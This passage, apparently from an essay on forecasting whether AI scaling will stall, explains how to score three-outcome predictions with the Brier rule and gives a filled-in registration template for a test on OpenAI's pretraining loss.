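Adding a second company would reduce the risk of mistaking one developer's trouble for a general limit, but Anthropic's data make a weaker test. By 机器之心's figures, its loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.250 in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year, and then to 0.225 in November, or about 0.043 a year. Scaling OpenAI's thresholds to Anthropic's recent rate would put them at about 0.014 and 0.027 a year. A return to Anthropic's older rate of 0.020 would fall between them and leave the prediction undecided.

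### Scoring the forecast

Nobody will observe a stall directly, so forecasters can score only their forecast of the measured result. For each possible result, the Brier rule subtracts 1 from the forecast probability if the result happened, or 0 if it didn't, and squares the difference. The score is the sum of these squares. With three possible results, a perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2.

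The forecaster above gave 24% to a flat result, 19% to an undecided one and 57% to a large fall. If loss falls by more than 0.10, the score is:

(0.24 − 0)² + (0.19 − 0)² + (0.57 − 1)² = 0.058 + 0.036 + 0.185 = 0.28

A rival who thinks a stall is 60% likely but agrees about what each theory predicts would forecast 52%, 17% and 31%.

| Result | Score with a 20% prior | Score with a 60% prior | Score for giving each result a third |
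|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Undecided | 1.04 | 1.06 | 0.67 |
| Large fall | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

Under this rule, forecasters get the best score on average by reporting what they really believe. The score on a single question still depends mostly on luck. A forecaster who correctly gives a large fall a 57% chance will see a different result 43% of the time, and will then score worse than someone who gave each result a one-third chance. Scores become informative over a dozen or more questions, which is another reason to register predictions for several measures and companies. A void test gets no score.

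### A one-page template

The right-hand column is filled in for the test on OpenAI's loss.

| Item | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Date and place | When and where the registration was published, in a form nobody can edit | December 2026, a public archive |
| Claim | What will stop or slow, and why | OpenAI's pretraining gains will shrink because scaling has reached a limit |
| Rival | What someone who disagrees expects on the same measure | Loss will keep falling at about the 2026 rate |
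| Scope | One model family by size, or the best models by date; which companies; whether unreleased models count | OpenAI's best base model by date, released or not |
| Measure | The main measure and a graded companion, with units | Loss per token on OpenAI's fixed sample of private code; no graded companion needed |
| Starting value | The score and model at the start | 0.732, the unreleased model of November 2026 |
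| Tasks or data | Number of questions, room to improve, tasks that the stall theory expects to rise, who keeps the questions private | The same code sample throughout, kept by OpenAI |
| Elicitation | Prompts, tools, attempts, and a cost limit per task | None |
| Post-training | Whether its gains count | No; a separate registration covers ECI |
| Thresholds | What counts for, against and as undecided | Fall of less than 0.05; more than 0.10; anything between |
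| Curve fitting, if used | Formulas, method of fitting, and number of new models needed | Not used |
| Voiding events | Each event, and whether it voids every result or only a flat one | New tokenizer without a retest, or new test code: void. Pause of up to three months: extend the deadline. Longer pause or an agreed limit on loss: void if flat |
| Deadline | Last date for a model, and last date for evidence | 30 November 2027; 31 January 2028, void if no figure by then |
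| Judge | A named person with no stake in the result, a substitute, and what they may see | An outside evaluator who can check the figure inside OpenAI |
| Probabilities | The chance of a stall, and of each result with and without one | 20%; flat 80% and 10%, undecided 15% and 20%, large fall 5% and 70% |
| Update | The probability of a stall after each result | Flat 67%, undecided 16%, large fall 2% |
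| Score | The scoring rule | Brier rule over the three results |
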